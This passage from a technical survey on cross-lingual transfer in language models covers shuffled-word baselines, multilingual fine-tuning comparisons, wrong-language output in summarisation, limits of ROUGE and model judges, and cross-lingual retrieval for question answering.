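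| Test (multilingual BERT) | Normal training, one language | Normal training, two languages | Shuffled training, one language | Shuffled training, two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, accuracy | 65.7 | 54.5 | 63.8 | 52.4 |
| PAWS-X, accuracy | 81.4 | 69.2 | 55.4 | 56.1 |
| XQuAD, F1 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 62.8 | 40.6 |

On XNLI and XQuAD, shuffling lowered scores by less than two points in the same-language tests. Rajaee and Monz conclude that good scores on these tests need little linguistic understanding. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because a shuffled pair still shows the model which words occur together under each label, and the model can learn from their meanings as well as from exact repetition. If "asleep" in the premise and "awake" in the hypothesis usually occur under the contradiction label, the model can apply this to German words with the same meanings. The experiment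 does show that XNLI scores don't distinguish a model that compares whole sentences from one that compares collections of words.

On PAWS-X, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 55.4% with shuffled words, near chance for a task with two labels. The English dataset it is based on consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words. For example, "The bus from Oslo to Bergen was late" and "The bus from Bergen to Oslo was late" contain the same words but differ in meaning, and shuffling removes the word order that distinguishes them. The model didn't learn the task from shuffled data even in English, where it scored 57.1%.

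The drop on PAWS-X shows that fine-tuning can teach something that depends on word order, so the shuffling control works. Without this result, one could argue that shuffling is harmless, perhaps because a pre-trained model already understands sentences and needs fine-tuning only to learn what the labels mean. The PAWS-X results also count against the broadest version of Rajaee and Monz's conclusion. After normal English training, multilingual BERT scored 84.6% on German PAWS-X and 77.0% on Chinese. Counting shared words could not have produced these scores, so some sensitivity to sentence structure must have carried over from English.

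PAWS-X also complicates the explanation of the mixed-language results. Nearly all its pairs share most of their words, so a model shouldn't learn from its training data that shared words signal a paraphrase. Yet in mixed-language tests, multilingual BERT's accuracy on true paraphrases fell from 81.4% to 45.7%, much as it had on entailments. Rajaee and Monz suggest that the bias might come from pre-training, or from shared phrases of two or three words. A drop in accuracy on mixed-language inputs therefore isn't enough to show that a model learned a shortcut in fine-tuning.

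One recommendation is to report a second baseline alongside random guessing, such as the score after shuffled training. Compared with that score, normal training adds 26 points on PAWS-X but only 1.9 on XNLI.

### Comparing one source language with many

Researchers also need a fair baseline when they test whether fine-tuning in several languages improves transfer. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2025), in *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense*, studied a task in which a model decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. "Date", for example, can mean an evening out or a day on the calendar. Languages divide up senses differently, so a model can't simply match each English sense to a foreign one. The English word "mole" can mean a spot on the skin or a burrowing animal, while the Hindi word for the spot, "til", can also mean a sesame seed.

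Models fine-tuned on all the available languages often looked better than models fine-tuned on one, but the comparison was unfair. The multilingual training set had 122,400 examples, while the English set had 15,100. The multilingual set also included most of the test languages, so models fine-tuned on it were tested mostly on languages from their fine-tuning data, unlike the single-language models.

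Goworek and Dubossarsky cut the multilingual, English, French and German training sets to 8,750 examples each and left the target language out of the multilingual set. The sets for other languages were too small to cut. With these controls, an XLM-R model fine-tuned only on English beat one fine-tuned on the multilingual set in all six comparisons on German, French, Hindi and Chinese data, by 0.1 to 5.1 points. They suspect that the English examples were better made, so the result doesn't show that English is the best source language in general. They also tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a much larger, generative model. It gained more from multilingual data than the encoders did, but under the same controls a single source language again did best, this time German.

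### Large language models

The XNLI, PAWS-X and XQuAD experiments above used small models from 2018 to 2021. Researchers still fine-tune large language models this way. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025), for example, describes training on 100,000 English XNLI pairs and testing in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. But a large model can also do the task from a description alone. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), the prompt defines the three labels and gives the premise and hypothesis in the target language. This is direct testing, so the model may already have been trained on XNLI in many languages.

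Large models handle mixed-language reading much better. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval*, gave models English passages from XQuAD with questions in 11 other languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) had an F1 score of 83.3 when everything was in English, 78.8 when only the question was in another language, and 75.7 when both passage and question were in that language. Having the passage in English therefore helped more than mixing languages hurt. GPT-4o's drop with mixed languages was much smaller than that of XLM-R, which fell from 72.0 to 36.8. However, this test was easier than Rajaee and Monz's, which also paired languages such as Thai and Arabic, and the prompts contained two solved examples.

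Much of the improvement seems to come from post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes instruction tuning. Gao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 49.0 on mixed inputs before post-training and 72.1 after. Its all-English score rose only from 76.0 to 77.9.

Evidence on inference between languages is weaker. In *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2025) generated premises and hypotheses from logical templates, machine-translated them, and tested six smaller models on every pairing of six languages. They report that mixing languages doesn't lower accuracy and can even raise it. But most of the models scored close to one third, the accuracy expected from guessing. Gemma 7B rose from 17.0% on English pairs to 32.9% with an English premise and a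 Hindi hypothesis, which is still only about chance. Only Fanar 9B clearly did better than guessing. It scored 65.1% on English pairs and between 41.3% and 67.0% on mixed ones, with many of its lowest scores on pairs involving Swahili or Hindi.

People who speak several languages also mix them within a sentence. *Lost in the Mix* (2025) reports that putting English words into text in another language often improves a model's comprehension, especially if the model is weak in that language. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), by contrast, reports that mixed-language questions often lower performance compared with questions in one language. Both can be true if the effect depends on which language is added.

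Large models still answer questions about English text better than questions about text in most other languages. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, Da Silva and Eicher (2026) tested five recent models on 150 articles from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, which are translated from English into a very wide range of languages. They varied the language of the article but kept the questions and answers in English. On the harder questions, the average score was 0.456 with English articles and 0.078 (about 17%) lower across 16 other languages. The loss was generally larger for languages with less digital text. It was no smaller for articles published after a model's training data ended, so memorisation is unlikely to explain it.

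Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. Most of the questions and reference answers came from the English articles, so a model reading English can copy the expected words, while one reading Portuguese has to translate to find them. Even in Portuguese, which has plenty of training text, the score was 0.061 lower than in English, which is most of the average loss. The biggest losses were on questions that required extracting or rearranging stated information, where copying helps most. But wording probably isn't the whole explanation. Da Silva and Eicher also had people compare pairs of answers without knowing the language of the article. When these people had a preference, they chose the answer from the language with more digital resources 61.6% of the time.

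## Skill transfer in summarisation and instruction following

A model trained on English examples of natural language inference learns to choose among three labels, which also apply to Urdu. Training on English summarisation examples instead teaches it to write English sentences. To summarise an Urdu article in Urdu, the model must write in Urdu while using a skill it has practised only in English.

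Li and Murray (2023), in *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?*, measure this difference with what they call label overlap. For $n$ inputs in a source language $s$ and their translations into a target language $t$, it is

$$d(s,t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\,l(c_s^i) = l(c_t^i)\,\big],$$

where $l(c)$ is the correct output for input $c$, and the term in the sum is 1 if the two outputs are identical and 0 if they are not. For judging paraphrases, the overlap is 100%. For WikiLingua, a collection of how-to guides with summaries, it is 0.13% across five languages, and even that consists mainly of numbers and names. Finding an answer in a passage falls in between, because many answers are dates or other numbers. A model that treated a French sentence exactly like its English translation would therefore label it correctly but summarise it in English.

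### English summaries of Russian and Thai guides

Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*, found that models often do this. They fine-tuned mT5 on only the English part of WikiLingua, then had it summarise guides in the other 17 languages. They tried five sizes of mT5, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, and two kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes all the model's weights, while prompt tuning keeps them fixed and trains only a short sequence of artificial tokens, usually 100, placed before every input.

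After full fine-tuning on English summaries, the smallest model never summarised Russian guides in Russian, and the largest did so 57.5% of the time. With prompt tuning, the figures were 10.1% and 84.4%. Models learned the English task less well with prompt tuning, but the largest model wrote better Thai summaries, scoring 37.4 for overlap with the reference summaries, compared with 30.1 after full fine-tuning. Changing fewer parameters seems to have preserved more of the model's ability in other languages. Even so, training the largest model on summaries in every language gave scores 5.8 points higher in Vietnamese and 12.8 points higher in Thai than the best result from English summaries alone.

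Vu and colleagues describe the problem as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys an earlier ability. At the first saved checkpoint, after only 5,000 of 100,000 steps of full fine-tuning, more than 60% of the characters in the largest model's Russian and Thai summaries were ASCII, which includes the English alphabet but no Russian or Thai letters. The share then fell somewhat, although the model was still training only on English. A model can't relearn Thai from English examples, so the training had probably suppressed its Thai without erasing it.

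The test was also a little easier than a strictly zero-shot test, because for each target language Vu and colleagues kept the checkpoint that scored best on 250 labelled examples in that language. Someone with no Thai summaries couldn't choose a checkpoint this way, and might pick one that writes even more English.

### Causes and remedies

Li and Murray attribute output in the wrong language to a side effect of the way skills transfer, in which the model loses the distinction between languages that it needs to write in the right one. They used mT5's encoder, the part that processes the input, to turn English sentences and their translations into lists of numbers, and measured how similar the lists in each pair were. Fine-tuning on English examples increased the similarity for both labelling and summarising. Greater similarity went with better transfer on part-of-speech labelling and paraphrase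 recognition (rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.91), but with worse transfer on three writing tasks, though those correlations were much weaker (−0.33 to −0.39).

Li and Murray's remedy is to fine-tune on two source languages while keeping the total number of examples the same. Using Chinese as well as English improved WikiLingua summaries in 13 of 15 other languages. This might work, as they argue, by keeping the representations of different languages less similar. A simpler possible explanation is that a model trained only on English summaries can ignore the language of the input and always write English, whereas one trained on English and Chinese has to match the input language. But that can't be the whole explanation, because then any second language should help. When models wrote titles for French texts, adding Chinese to English raised the score from 25.3 to 27.4, but adding German lowered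 it to 22.3. Li and Murray suggest that a language with a different script does more to keep the representations apart.

They also used similarity to choose a checkpoint without labelled target-language examples. In a story-completion task, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest similarity instead of the best English score raised the Chinese score from 20.3 to 26.4. Choosing with labelled Chinese examples gave 28.1. Since similarity tends to rise during training, choosing the lowest similarity probably favours early checkpoints, and part of the benefit may come from stopping training sooner.

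Chirkova and Nikoulina found that a much simpler change, lowering the learning rate, removes most wrong-language output. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. In *Key ingredients*, they fine-tuned mT5 and a similar model, mBART, on English BBC news summaries at different learning rates and tested them in Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish. At high rates, the models learned the English task but wrote English summaries of articles in other languages. At lower rates, they still learned the task and wrote almost entirely in the target language, with a 580-million-parameter mT5 doing so for 99.7% of its summaries. Chirkova and Nikoulina then compared the published remedies, choosing a suitable learning rate for each.

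| Remedy | Idea behind it | Effect on summaries with a tuned learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice at continuing raw text before fine-tuning | Gets the model used to writing whole passages | Helped mBART with most methods, but made almost no difference to fully fine-tuned mT5 |
| Freezing the part of the model that writes | Protects its ability to write in many languages | Consistently helped mBART, but not mT5 |
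| Mixing in raw target-language text | Keeps the target languages in use | Often lowered scores and lengthened the output |
| Several source languages | Separates the task from any one language | Consistently helped mT5, but not mBART |
| Adapters (small trainable modules in a frozen model) | Changes fewer parameters | About as good as full fine-tuning, or slightly worse |

Mixing in raw text had looked better in Vu and colleagues' experiments, where replacing 1% of the training examples with it made target-language output more likely in every condition. This was probably because their models produced much more wrong-language output to begin with. Chirkova and Nikoulina couldn't find out what learning rate Vu and colleagues had used, so it is unclear how much of that wrong-language output came from setting the rate too high.

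The usual alternative to transfer is to machine-translate the English training data into each target language. The 580-million-parameter mT5 scored 8.5 for word pairs shared with the reference summaries when trained this way, 8.0 when trained on English alone, and 9.0 when trained on English, Japanese and Arabic summaries. By this measure, transfer can match translation, which takes more computing power and introduces errors. In one example, models trained on translated French data used the masculine article "un" for a female professor.

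### What overlap scores miss

Most of these comparisons rely on ROUGE, a family of scores that compare a summary with a reference summary. For single words, the usual version is

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2m}{r + c},$$

where $m$ is the number of words they share, and $r$ and $c$ are the lengths of the reference and the model's summary. Suppose the reference is "The council approved the new bridge". "The council rejected the new bridge" shares five of its six words and scores 10/12, or 83%, although it reports the opposite. "Councillors voted to build another crossing" is correct and scores zero. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Thai, Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so Vu and colleagues counted pieces of words instead.

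A correct summary in the wrong language also scores close to zero. Two of the researchers, one a native speaker of Vietnamese and the other of Hindi, read 50 summaries from each tuning method in their language. After full fine-tuning, the largest model often mixed languages, for example writing "Go to a" in English and then the Hindi word for "dentist". A bilingual reader could generally understand these summaries, and they covered the guides reasonably well. In Vietnamese, prompt tuning scored 38.0 and full fine-tuning 34.0, but the quality seemed similar once the reader mentally translated the English words, so the gap was mostly a difference in language.

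The same confusion affects factual questions. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) added a distracting Hindi text to the prompts of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The model wrote 58% of its answers in Hindi script, and its apparent hallucination rate was 71%. The researchers read 148 answers that had changed script, all to questions the model had answered correctly without the Hindi text, and found that 120 were still correct. Adjusting for this lowered the hallucination rate to 47%.

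Output language needs its own score, and the result depends on the unit of measurement. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) measures wrong-language output in summaries by token, by line and by whole response. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) uses a stricter measure, in which a response passes only if every line is in the requested language. If a five-line Korean summary contains one English line, the line-level error is 20%, a whole-response check would probably find no error, and the summary fails the stricter measure. A single English word inside a Korean line might register only at the token level. But the token check is based on characters, so it can't distinguish French from English, and it could count a company name in Latin letters as an error.

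*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* goes too far in arguing that transfer cannot be assessed without valid output in the target language. A user who asked for a Vietnamese summary of a Vietnamese guide has reason to complain if half of it is in English, but the summary can still show that the model picked out the guide's main points.

A summary can also be fluent and in the right language but still wrong. One article in Chirkova and Nikoulina's French test was about Hulda Swai, a Tanzanian professor who had won an African Union prize for science. One version of mBART wrote, in good French, that a former professor at the University of Durban had received a prize from the World Bank. Another version wrote only a teaser, "Not to be missed on BBC Africa: A motivated and focused woman". The first summary fails on faithfulness, meaning agreement with the source text, and the second fails on content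 because it doesn't mention the prize.

These faults vary by language. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) counts each type of error separately in 200 examples per language, which shows differences that a single score per language would not. Bengali had 11 language errors, 10 cases of unnatural wording and 2 hallucinations. Arabic had 4 hallucinations but no language errors or unnatural wording.

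Even in English, *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) found only a weak correlation between ROUGE and human ratings for models that write summaries in their own words. In *Beyond N-Grams*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) tested the correlation in eight other languages. They asked people to rate summaries by GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 for coherence and completeness, after deliberately damaging a third of the summaries to widen the range of quality. The correlation between ROUGE-1 and coherence was 0.27 for Japanese and Turkish together, and −0.25 for Arabic and Hebrew. In Arabic and Hebrew, a single word often combines several units of meaning, so two summaries can share content without sharing whole words. Splitting the words into smaller pieces before comparing them raised the correlation from −0.25 to 0.10.

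Combining two languages may have exaggerated the negative correlation. The average coherence rating was 3.8 in Hebrew and 2.6 in Arabic. If Hebrew summaries also shared fewer words with their references, the combined correlation could be negative even if ROUGE worked tolerably well in each language. The best measure of coherence for these two languages was COMET, a model trained to rate translations, and its correlation with the human ratings was only 0.35.

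Researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge, but how well its ratings match people's can also depend on the language. Mondshine and colleagues found that Gemini's ratings of coherence had a correlation with human ratings of 0.19 in languages with more training text and 0.13 in those with less. Judging is also a skill that may not transfer between languages. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges trained in English, Spanish or Basque. Training in the language of the test worked best, but training in another language was still better than none.

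### Instruction following in twelve languages

Open-ended requests rarely have one correct response to compare with, so Shaham and colleagues used a judge model to choose between two responses. They took 4,640 English requests, such as "How to keep a dog hydrated?", along with their responses. Of these pairs, 1,000 came from LIMA, a small, carefully selected dataset, and 3,640 came from the OpenAssistant collection. They machine-translated the pairs into 11 other languages and tuned a separate copy of PaLM 2-S, a smaller version of PaLM 2, on the pairs in each of the 12 languages. They tested the models on 617 other requests, translated in the same way.

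In each target language, a copy's opponent is the copy tuned in that language. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, sees the two responses to a request twice, in opposite orders. A response wins if the judge picks it both times. If the judge's choice changes with the order, the result is a tie. The score is

$$IF = 100 \times \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{N},$$

where $W$ is the number of wins, $T$ the number of ties and $N$ the number of requests, so 50% means parity.

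Suppose the copy tuned on Hindi answers the 617 requests in Swahili. Against the copy tuned on Swahili, it wins 120, ties 170 and loses 327, so its score is (120 + 85) / 617, or 33.2%. It would get the same score with 205 wins, no ties and 412 losses, although it would have given the better response far more often. A tie is also ambiguous, because the responses may be equally good or the judge may favour whichever comes first. With 617 requests, the standard error can be as large as 2 percentage points, so small differences between languages mean little.

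Shaham and colleagues checked the judge against native speakers on 50 requests in each of four languages. Its judgments matched theirs 79.5% of the time in English and 75% in Hebrew, while the speakers agreed with each other 85% of the time in English and 82% in Hebrew. The judge was therefore less reliable than a person, especially in Hebrew, but good enough to detect large differences.

Tuning in any of the 12 languages improved instruction following in the others. The copy tuned on Hindi had the lowest average, yet it scored above 30% in 9 of the 11 other languages. English, Italian and Spanish were the best source languages. Shaham and colleagues also read 240 responses from copies tuned in other languages and found only one in the wrong language. They had to check by hand because model judges often overlook a reply in the wrong language, even when instructed not to.

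They then replaced 40 examples in the English tuning set, about 1% of it, with examples in the other 11 languages. Scores in those languages rose considerably, with fewer than four examples per language. When they repeated the experiment with only five additional languages, scores also rose in six languages that were absent from the tuning data. The added examples probably weaken the association between following instructions and English, since so few could hardly teach a model Finnish or Swahili. A model tuned on a set divided evenly among all 12 languages roughly matched or beat the single-language copies in 8 of them, although each copy had trained on 12 times as many examples in its own language.

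Shaham and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed and added one language at a time, to separate the effect of the number of languages from that of the number of examples. The average score in six unseen languages rose with the second language and approached 50% with three or four. Adding more languages made no clear difference.

Similarity between languages did not predict transfer well. Shaham and colleagues tuned a separate copy of the model on each of seven Slavic languages and tested it on the other six. Serbian and Russian both use the Cyrillic alphabet, but Croatian and Czech, which use the Latin alphabet, transferred better to Russian than Serbian did. Speakers of Slovak and Czech can largely understand each other, yet Slovak was the worst source for Czech. Since all seven languages are related, this experiment can't show whether transfer is weaker between distant languages.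 The amount of pre-training text in the source language was also a poor predictor of transfer, with a correlation of 0.22.

### Helpful answers with weaker facts

Shaham and colleagues' score doesn't measure whether factual knowledge has also transferred. Both models being compared start from the same PaLM 2, and a few thousand tuning examples add few facts. If PaLM 2 can't recall a fact in Swahili, both responses will probably lack it, and they can still be rated equal.

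Chirkova and Nikoulina tested English-only instruction tuning on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, pre-trained mostly on English and tuned on 15,000 requests and responses. Fluent speakers read the model's answers to 30 requests in each language and rated factual accuracy separately from five other qualities, each from 0 to 2.

| Quality | English | Average of French, Portuguese and Russian |
|---|---|---|
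| Helpfulness | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| Correct language | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| Fluency | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.80 | 1.46 |
| Logical coherence | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| Harmlessness | 2.00 | 1.98 |

Factual accuracy fell by 0.34 outside English, while the scores for correct language, fluency and coherence each fell by less than 0.2. Chirkova and Nikoulina consider this loss of accuracy one of the main reasons the responses were less helpful. When asked for the rules of sports popular in the United States, the model explained them well in English but often invented them in the other languages. It had learned to respond to such a request by explaining rules, but in the other languages it often failed to use the rules it could recall in English.

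In a second test, Chirkova and Nikoulina added conditions to the requests, such as using simple words or listing a certain number of options. The model met 62% of these conditions in English and 65% in Russian, so the ability to follow them transferred with no visible loss. But its answers were less helpful in Russian, scoring 1.31 compared with 1.49 in English.

Adding machine-translated requests and responses to the tuning data raised the score for correct language from 1.87 to 1.96, but factual accuracy dropped from 1.46 to 1.24. This is consistent with the extra examples improving the skill of replying in the right language without supplying the missing facts. The size of the factual gap is less certain, because people rated only 30 requests and different people rated different languages. The gap was 0.34 in their ratings, but 0.21 when GPT-3.5 judged responses to 113 requests. Some errors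 may also come from the difficulty of writing a long answer in a weaker language. Asking for each fact in a short question would help to rule this out.

Shaham and colleagues credit multilingual pre-training for their copies of PaLM 2 replying in the right language, but LLaMA 2 usually did too, given enough examples and a suitable learning rate. When Chirkova and Nikoulina tuned LLaMA 2 on only the 1,000 LIMA examples, it scored 1.27 for correct language and 0.94 for helpfulness outside English, compared with 1.60 for helpfulness in English. GPT-3.5 rated the non-English answers 1.52 for helpfulness, apparently because they were long. A developer who tested only in English, or relied only on GPT-3.5's ratings, could easily miss the problem.

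### Evidence from newer models

Wrong-language output is now rare in the leading models, but open models from 2024 still produced it when asked to write in languages with little training text. Palen-Michel and Lignos (2025), in *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages*, prompted models to summarise news articles in the language of the article. For Khmer articles, 76% of Mixtral's output was in English, as was 38% of the output of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. For Aya-101, the share was at most 1.6% in any language. Some of the English responses were plausible summaries. Others were apologies for being unable to do the task, or requests for an article that was already in the prompt. Larger models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, mostly wrote in the right language but sometimes added English comments to their summaries.

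*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) tested commercial and open-weight models on text in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Stray Latin letters appeared in 0.35% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.67% from GPT-5 Chat and 5.07% from the open-weight Qwen3 235B. All four models have newer successors. These results are consistent with Vu and colleagues' finding that larger models write in the wrong language less often, although the models also differ in training data and tuning.

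In Palen-Michel and Lignos's tests, fine-tuning a small model on summaries seemed to work better than prompting a large one. An mT5 model trained on summaries in many languages, including Khmer, had a ROUGE-L score of 31.3 in Khmer, compared with 15.0 for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. But the mT5 model had trained on summaries from the same collection, so it could copy their style and length. A judge model gave higher scores to the summaries of another large model, Aya Expanse. The judge's scores agreed less well with overlap scores such as ROUGE-L in less-resourced languages than in English, so it may be unreliable there. Palen-Michel and Lignos couldn't afford human raters, and without them it's hard to say which summaries were better.

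Faithfulness to a supplied text can be almost the same across languages. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) describes a system that summarises text from screenshots, tested in ten languages with judge prompts in the language of each text. Within each model family, the average faithfulness score varied by at most 0.12 between languages, much less than the differences between models in English. Scores for avoiding hallucination were all between 9.95 and 10.00. The same score fell sharply when the system had to compress its input much more, so the test could detect failures. But the texts were translations from English, which may be easier for these models than original writing in the other languages.

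Specialising in a language doesn't guarantee faithful summaries in it. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), which focuses on Arabic, reports unfaithful output rates of 1% for ALLaM and 15.67% for Jais-70B, two Arabic-focused models. The prompts contained all the facts needed for the summaries, whereas the factual weakness that Chirkova and Nikoulina found concerns recall from memory. Bajpai and colleagues compared 20 older and newer models and found no clear progress in such recall.

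A second tuning language also helps newer models, at least on tasks with a single correct answer. Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on mathematical word problems and API calling (turning a request into a correctly formatted command for another program). They kept all the English data and added the same examples in one other language. In languages absent from the tuning data, median accuracy rose by 3.4 points for API calling and 1.6 points for mathematics. English usually improved as well.

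Since this also doubled the number of training examples, some of the gain could come from extra practice. Shaham and colleagues kept the total fixed and still found that a second language helped. They saw little further improvement after three or four languages, whereas Dhaliwal and colleagues found that performance in languages with less training text kept improving as more languages were added. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) reports the largest gain from the first added language and smaller gains from later ones, up to seven.

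Dhaliwal and colleagues also found that adding tuning languages helped less in distant languages with little training text. Shaham and colleagues' finding that similarity hardly matters may therefore apply only within a family such as Slavic, or only when the model was pre-trained on plenty of text in the target language.

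## Open-domain question answering: facts in documents and facts in memory

In open-domain question answering, the system receives a question, such as "Who was the French prime minister in 1993?", but no accompanying text, whereas a news summariser is given the article that contains its facts. The system must therefore either search a collection of documents or use what it learned in training. Some researchers prefer the term "open-retrieval" for systems that search, because "open-domain" can also mean that the questions cover many subjects.

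A system can produce a Korean answer from English text either by retrieving the text when it receives the question (contextual knowledge) or by using what it learned from the text during training (parametric knowledge).

### Questions that need another language's Wikipedia

*XOR QA* (Asai, Kasai and colleagues, 2020) tests search across languages with about 40,000 questions in Arabic, Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu. Most multilingual question sets at the time were translated from English, and many of their questions were about American sport and politics. Asai and colleagues instead took questions that native speakers wrote for an earlier dataset, TyDi QA, and kept those for which annotators found no answer in the asker's language. For example, the Japanese Wikipedia article on the American politician Ron Paul didn't mention his college degree.

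Professional translators put the questions into English, and paid workers looked for answers in up to ten English Wikipedia articles per question. A program picked five paragraphs for them to read first, but 30% of the answers came from elsewhere in the articles, so the dataset isn't limited to what that program could find. The workers found answers to about half the questions. Translators then put the answers to the evaluation questions back into the original language. In Bengali, adding English Wikipedia raised the share of answerable questions from 42% to 82%.

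One of the Korean questions asks who was prime minister of France in 1993. The best of the systems that Asai and colleagues built would handle it in five steps:

1. Search Korean Wikipedia, and find no answer.
2. Translate the question into English.
3. Search English Wikipedia. One useful paragraph, about Nicolas Sarkozy, mentions that he was budget minister under "Prime Minister Édouard Balladur (1993–1995)".
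4. Read the paragraph and pick out "Édouard Balladur".
5. Translate the name into Korean, as "에두아르 발라뒤르".

The system gets the fact from the English paragraph, so it can succeed without having stored anything about Balladur. The rest is translating, searching and reading, which are skills, although the last step may also require knowing the usual Korean spelling of his name. France had two prime ministers that year, since Pierre Bérégovoy held the post until the end of March. A model that recalled Bérégovoy's name would be right, but its answer would be marked wrong under the answer key.

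Asai and colleagues defined three tasks, each covering more of this process. In XOR-Retrieve, the system only has to find the English paragraph, and the score is the percentage of questions whose answer appears in the first 5,000 tokens it retrieves. In XOR-EnglishSpan, it also has to pick out the English answer. In XOR-Full, it has to answer in the asker's language, using Wikipedia in both languages. The score for the last two tasks is F1 (word overlap).

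| How the system handles the question | XOR-Retrieve | XOR-EnglishSpan | XOR-Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation into English | 72.1 | 38.2 | not tested |
| Google's translation service | 67.2 | 32.9 | 18.7 |
| The researchers' own translation program | 50.0 | 20.5 | 13.7 |
| No translation, multilingual search | 48.0 | 17.2 | 15.7 |

Human translation removes the language difference between question and document, yet the F1 score was still only 38.2. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding and reading English text, so a low score on XOR QA isn't in itself evidence of poor transfer. Comparing rows is more useful. Replacing human translation with Google's lowered F1 by 5.3 points, and replacing it with the researchers' own program lowered it by 17.7. That program had little Telugu training data. Searches using its translations found the right text for only 22.7% of Telugu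 questions, compared with 44.9% for the multilingual system that skipped translation.

The XOR-Full scores are harder to interpret because about 69% of that task's test questions have answers in the asker's own language. A system could therefore raise its score substantially by getting better at answering Finnish questions from Finnish pages, for example.

### Searching across languages

In *CL-ReLKT* (Limkonchotiwat, Ponwitayarat and colleagues, 2022), the researchers call their method "language knowledge transfer", but what it transfers is a search skill. Their system turns each question and document into a list of numbers and returns the document whose list is closest to the question's. They trained a "teacher" version, then made a "student" copy and trained it on questions in other languages to minimise

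$$\beta\lVert T(q_{\text{en}})-S(q)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert T(d)-S(d)\rVert^2+\omega\lVert T(d)-S(q)\rVert^2.$$

Here $T$ and $S$ are the lists that the teacher and student produce, $q$ is a question in another language, $q_{\text{en}}$ is its English translation, and $d$ is the English document that contains the answer. The first term gives a question the same position in both languages, the second keeps the documents where they were, and the third moves the question towards its document. The weights $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\omega$ set the importance of each term.

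On XOR QA's Russian questions, the original system ranked the right document first 43.3% of the time, and the student 58.2%. In Finnish, which was absent from the original system's training data, the figure rose from 18.3% to 48.2%. This test was easier than Asai and colleagues' because the collection held only 12,895 documents instead of all of English Wikipedia. The student learned to match Finnish questions to English documents, which still supplied the facts.

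More recent systems pass the documents they find to a large language model, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. Such a model may have learned much of Wikipedia in training, which can hide search failures. *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues, 2025) therefore used laws and travel advice that the United Arab Emirates publishes in both Arabic and English. The researchers kept each document in only one of the two languages, chosen at random, and chose the language of each question independently. Their system retrieved 20 passages, re-ranked them, and gave the best five to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model.

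Without search, the model answered 27% of the questions about laws correctly. With the better of two search models, BGE-M3, it answered 60%. Amiraz and colleagues also measured each stage separately, counting only the questions that had survived the stage before:

$$P(\text{found}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{found}) \times P(\text{answered} \mid \text{kept}) = 0.82 \times 0.89 \times 0.79 \approx 0.58.$$

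The product is almost the same as the actual accuracy, so the model's memory seldom made up for a failed search.

When both the question and the law were in English, the system found a relevant passage 86% of the time and answered 68% of the questions correctly. When the question was in English and the law was in Arabic, these figures fell to 56% and 30%. Neither figure fell this much when the question was in Arabic and the law was in English. The other search model did badly in both mixed-language settings. It found a relevant passage for 46% of these questions, compared with 88% when the question and the law were in the same language.

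Amiraz and colleagues then restricted the search to documents in the right language, and the differences almost disappeared. The search models could match an English question to an Arabic law, but they often ranked irrelevant English passages above it when both languages were in the collection. Retrieving ten passages from each language raised the overall share of successful searches by about 3 to 5 points for BGE-M3 and about 20 for the other model. Someone who saw only the final answers could easily have blamed the language model for not using Arabic text it never received.

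When BGE-M3 found no relevant passage, accuracy on questions about the laws was about 10%, compared with 27% without search. The prompt instructed the model to use only the passages, which probably discouraged it from relying on its memory. The questions on which search failed may also have been harder.

Even when a search finds the right documents, a model can struggle with the languages involved. In *XRAG*, Liu, Trenous and colleagues (2025) tested five models on questions drawn from recent news that required outside documents. When the documents were all in one language and the question was in another, every model struggled to answer in the language of the question. When the documents were in several languages, the main difficulty was combining their information. *Not All Languages are Equal* (2024) reports that models scored poorly when they had to answer in the language of the question,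 but better when answers in the document's language also counted. The lenient score measures whether the model found the fact, while the strict score also measures whether the model can state that fact in the user's language.

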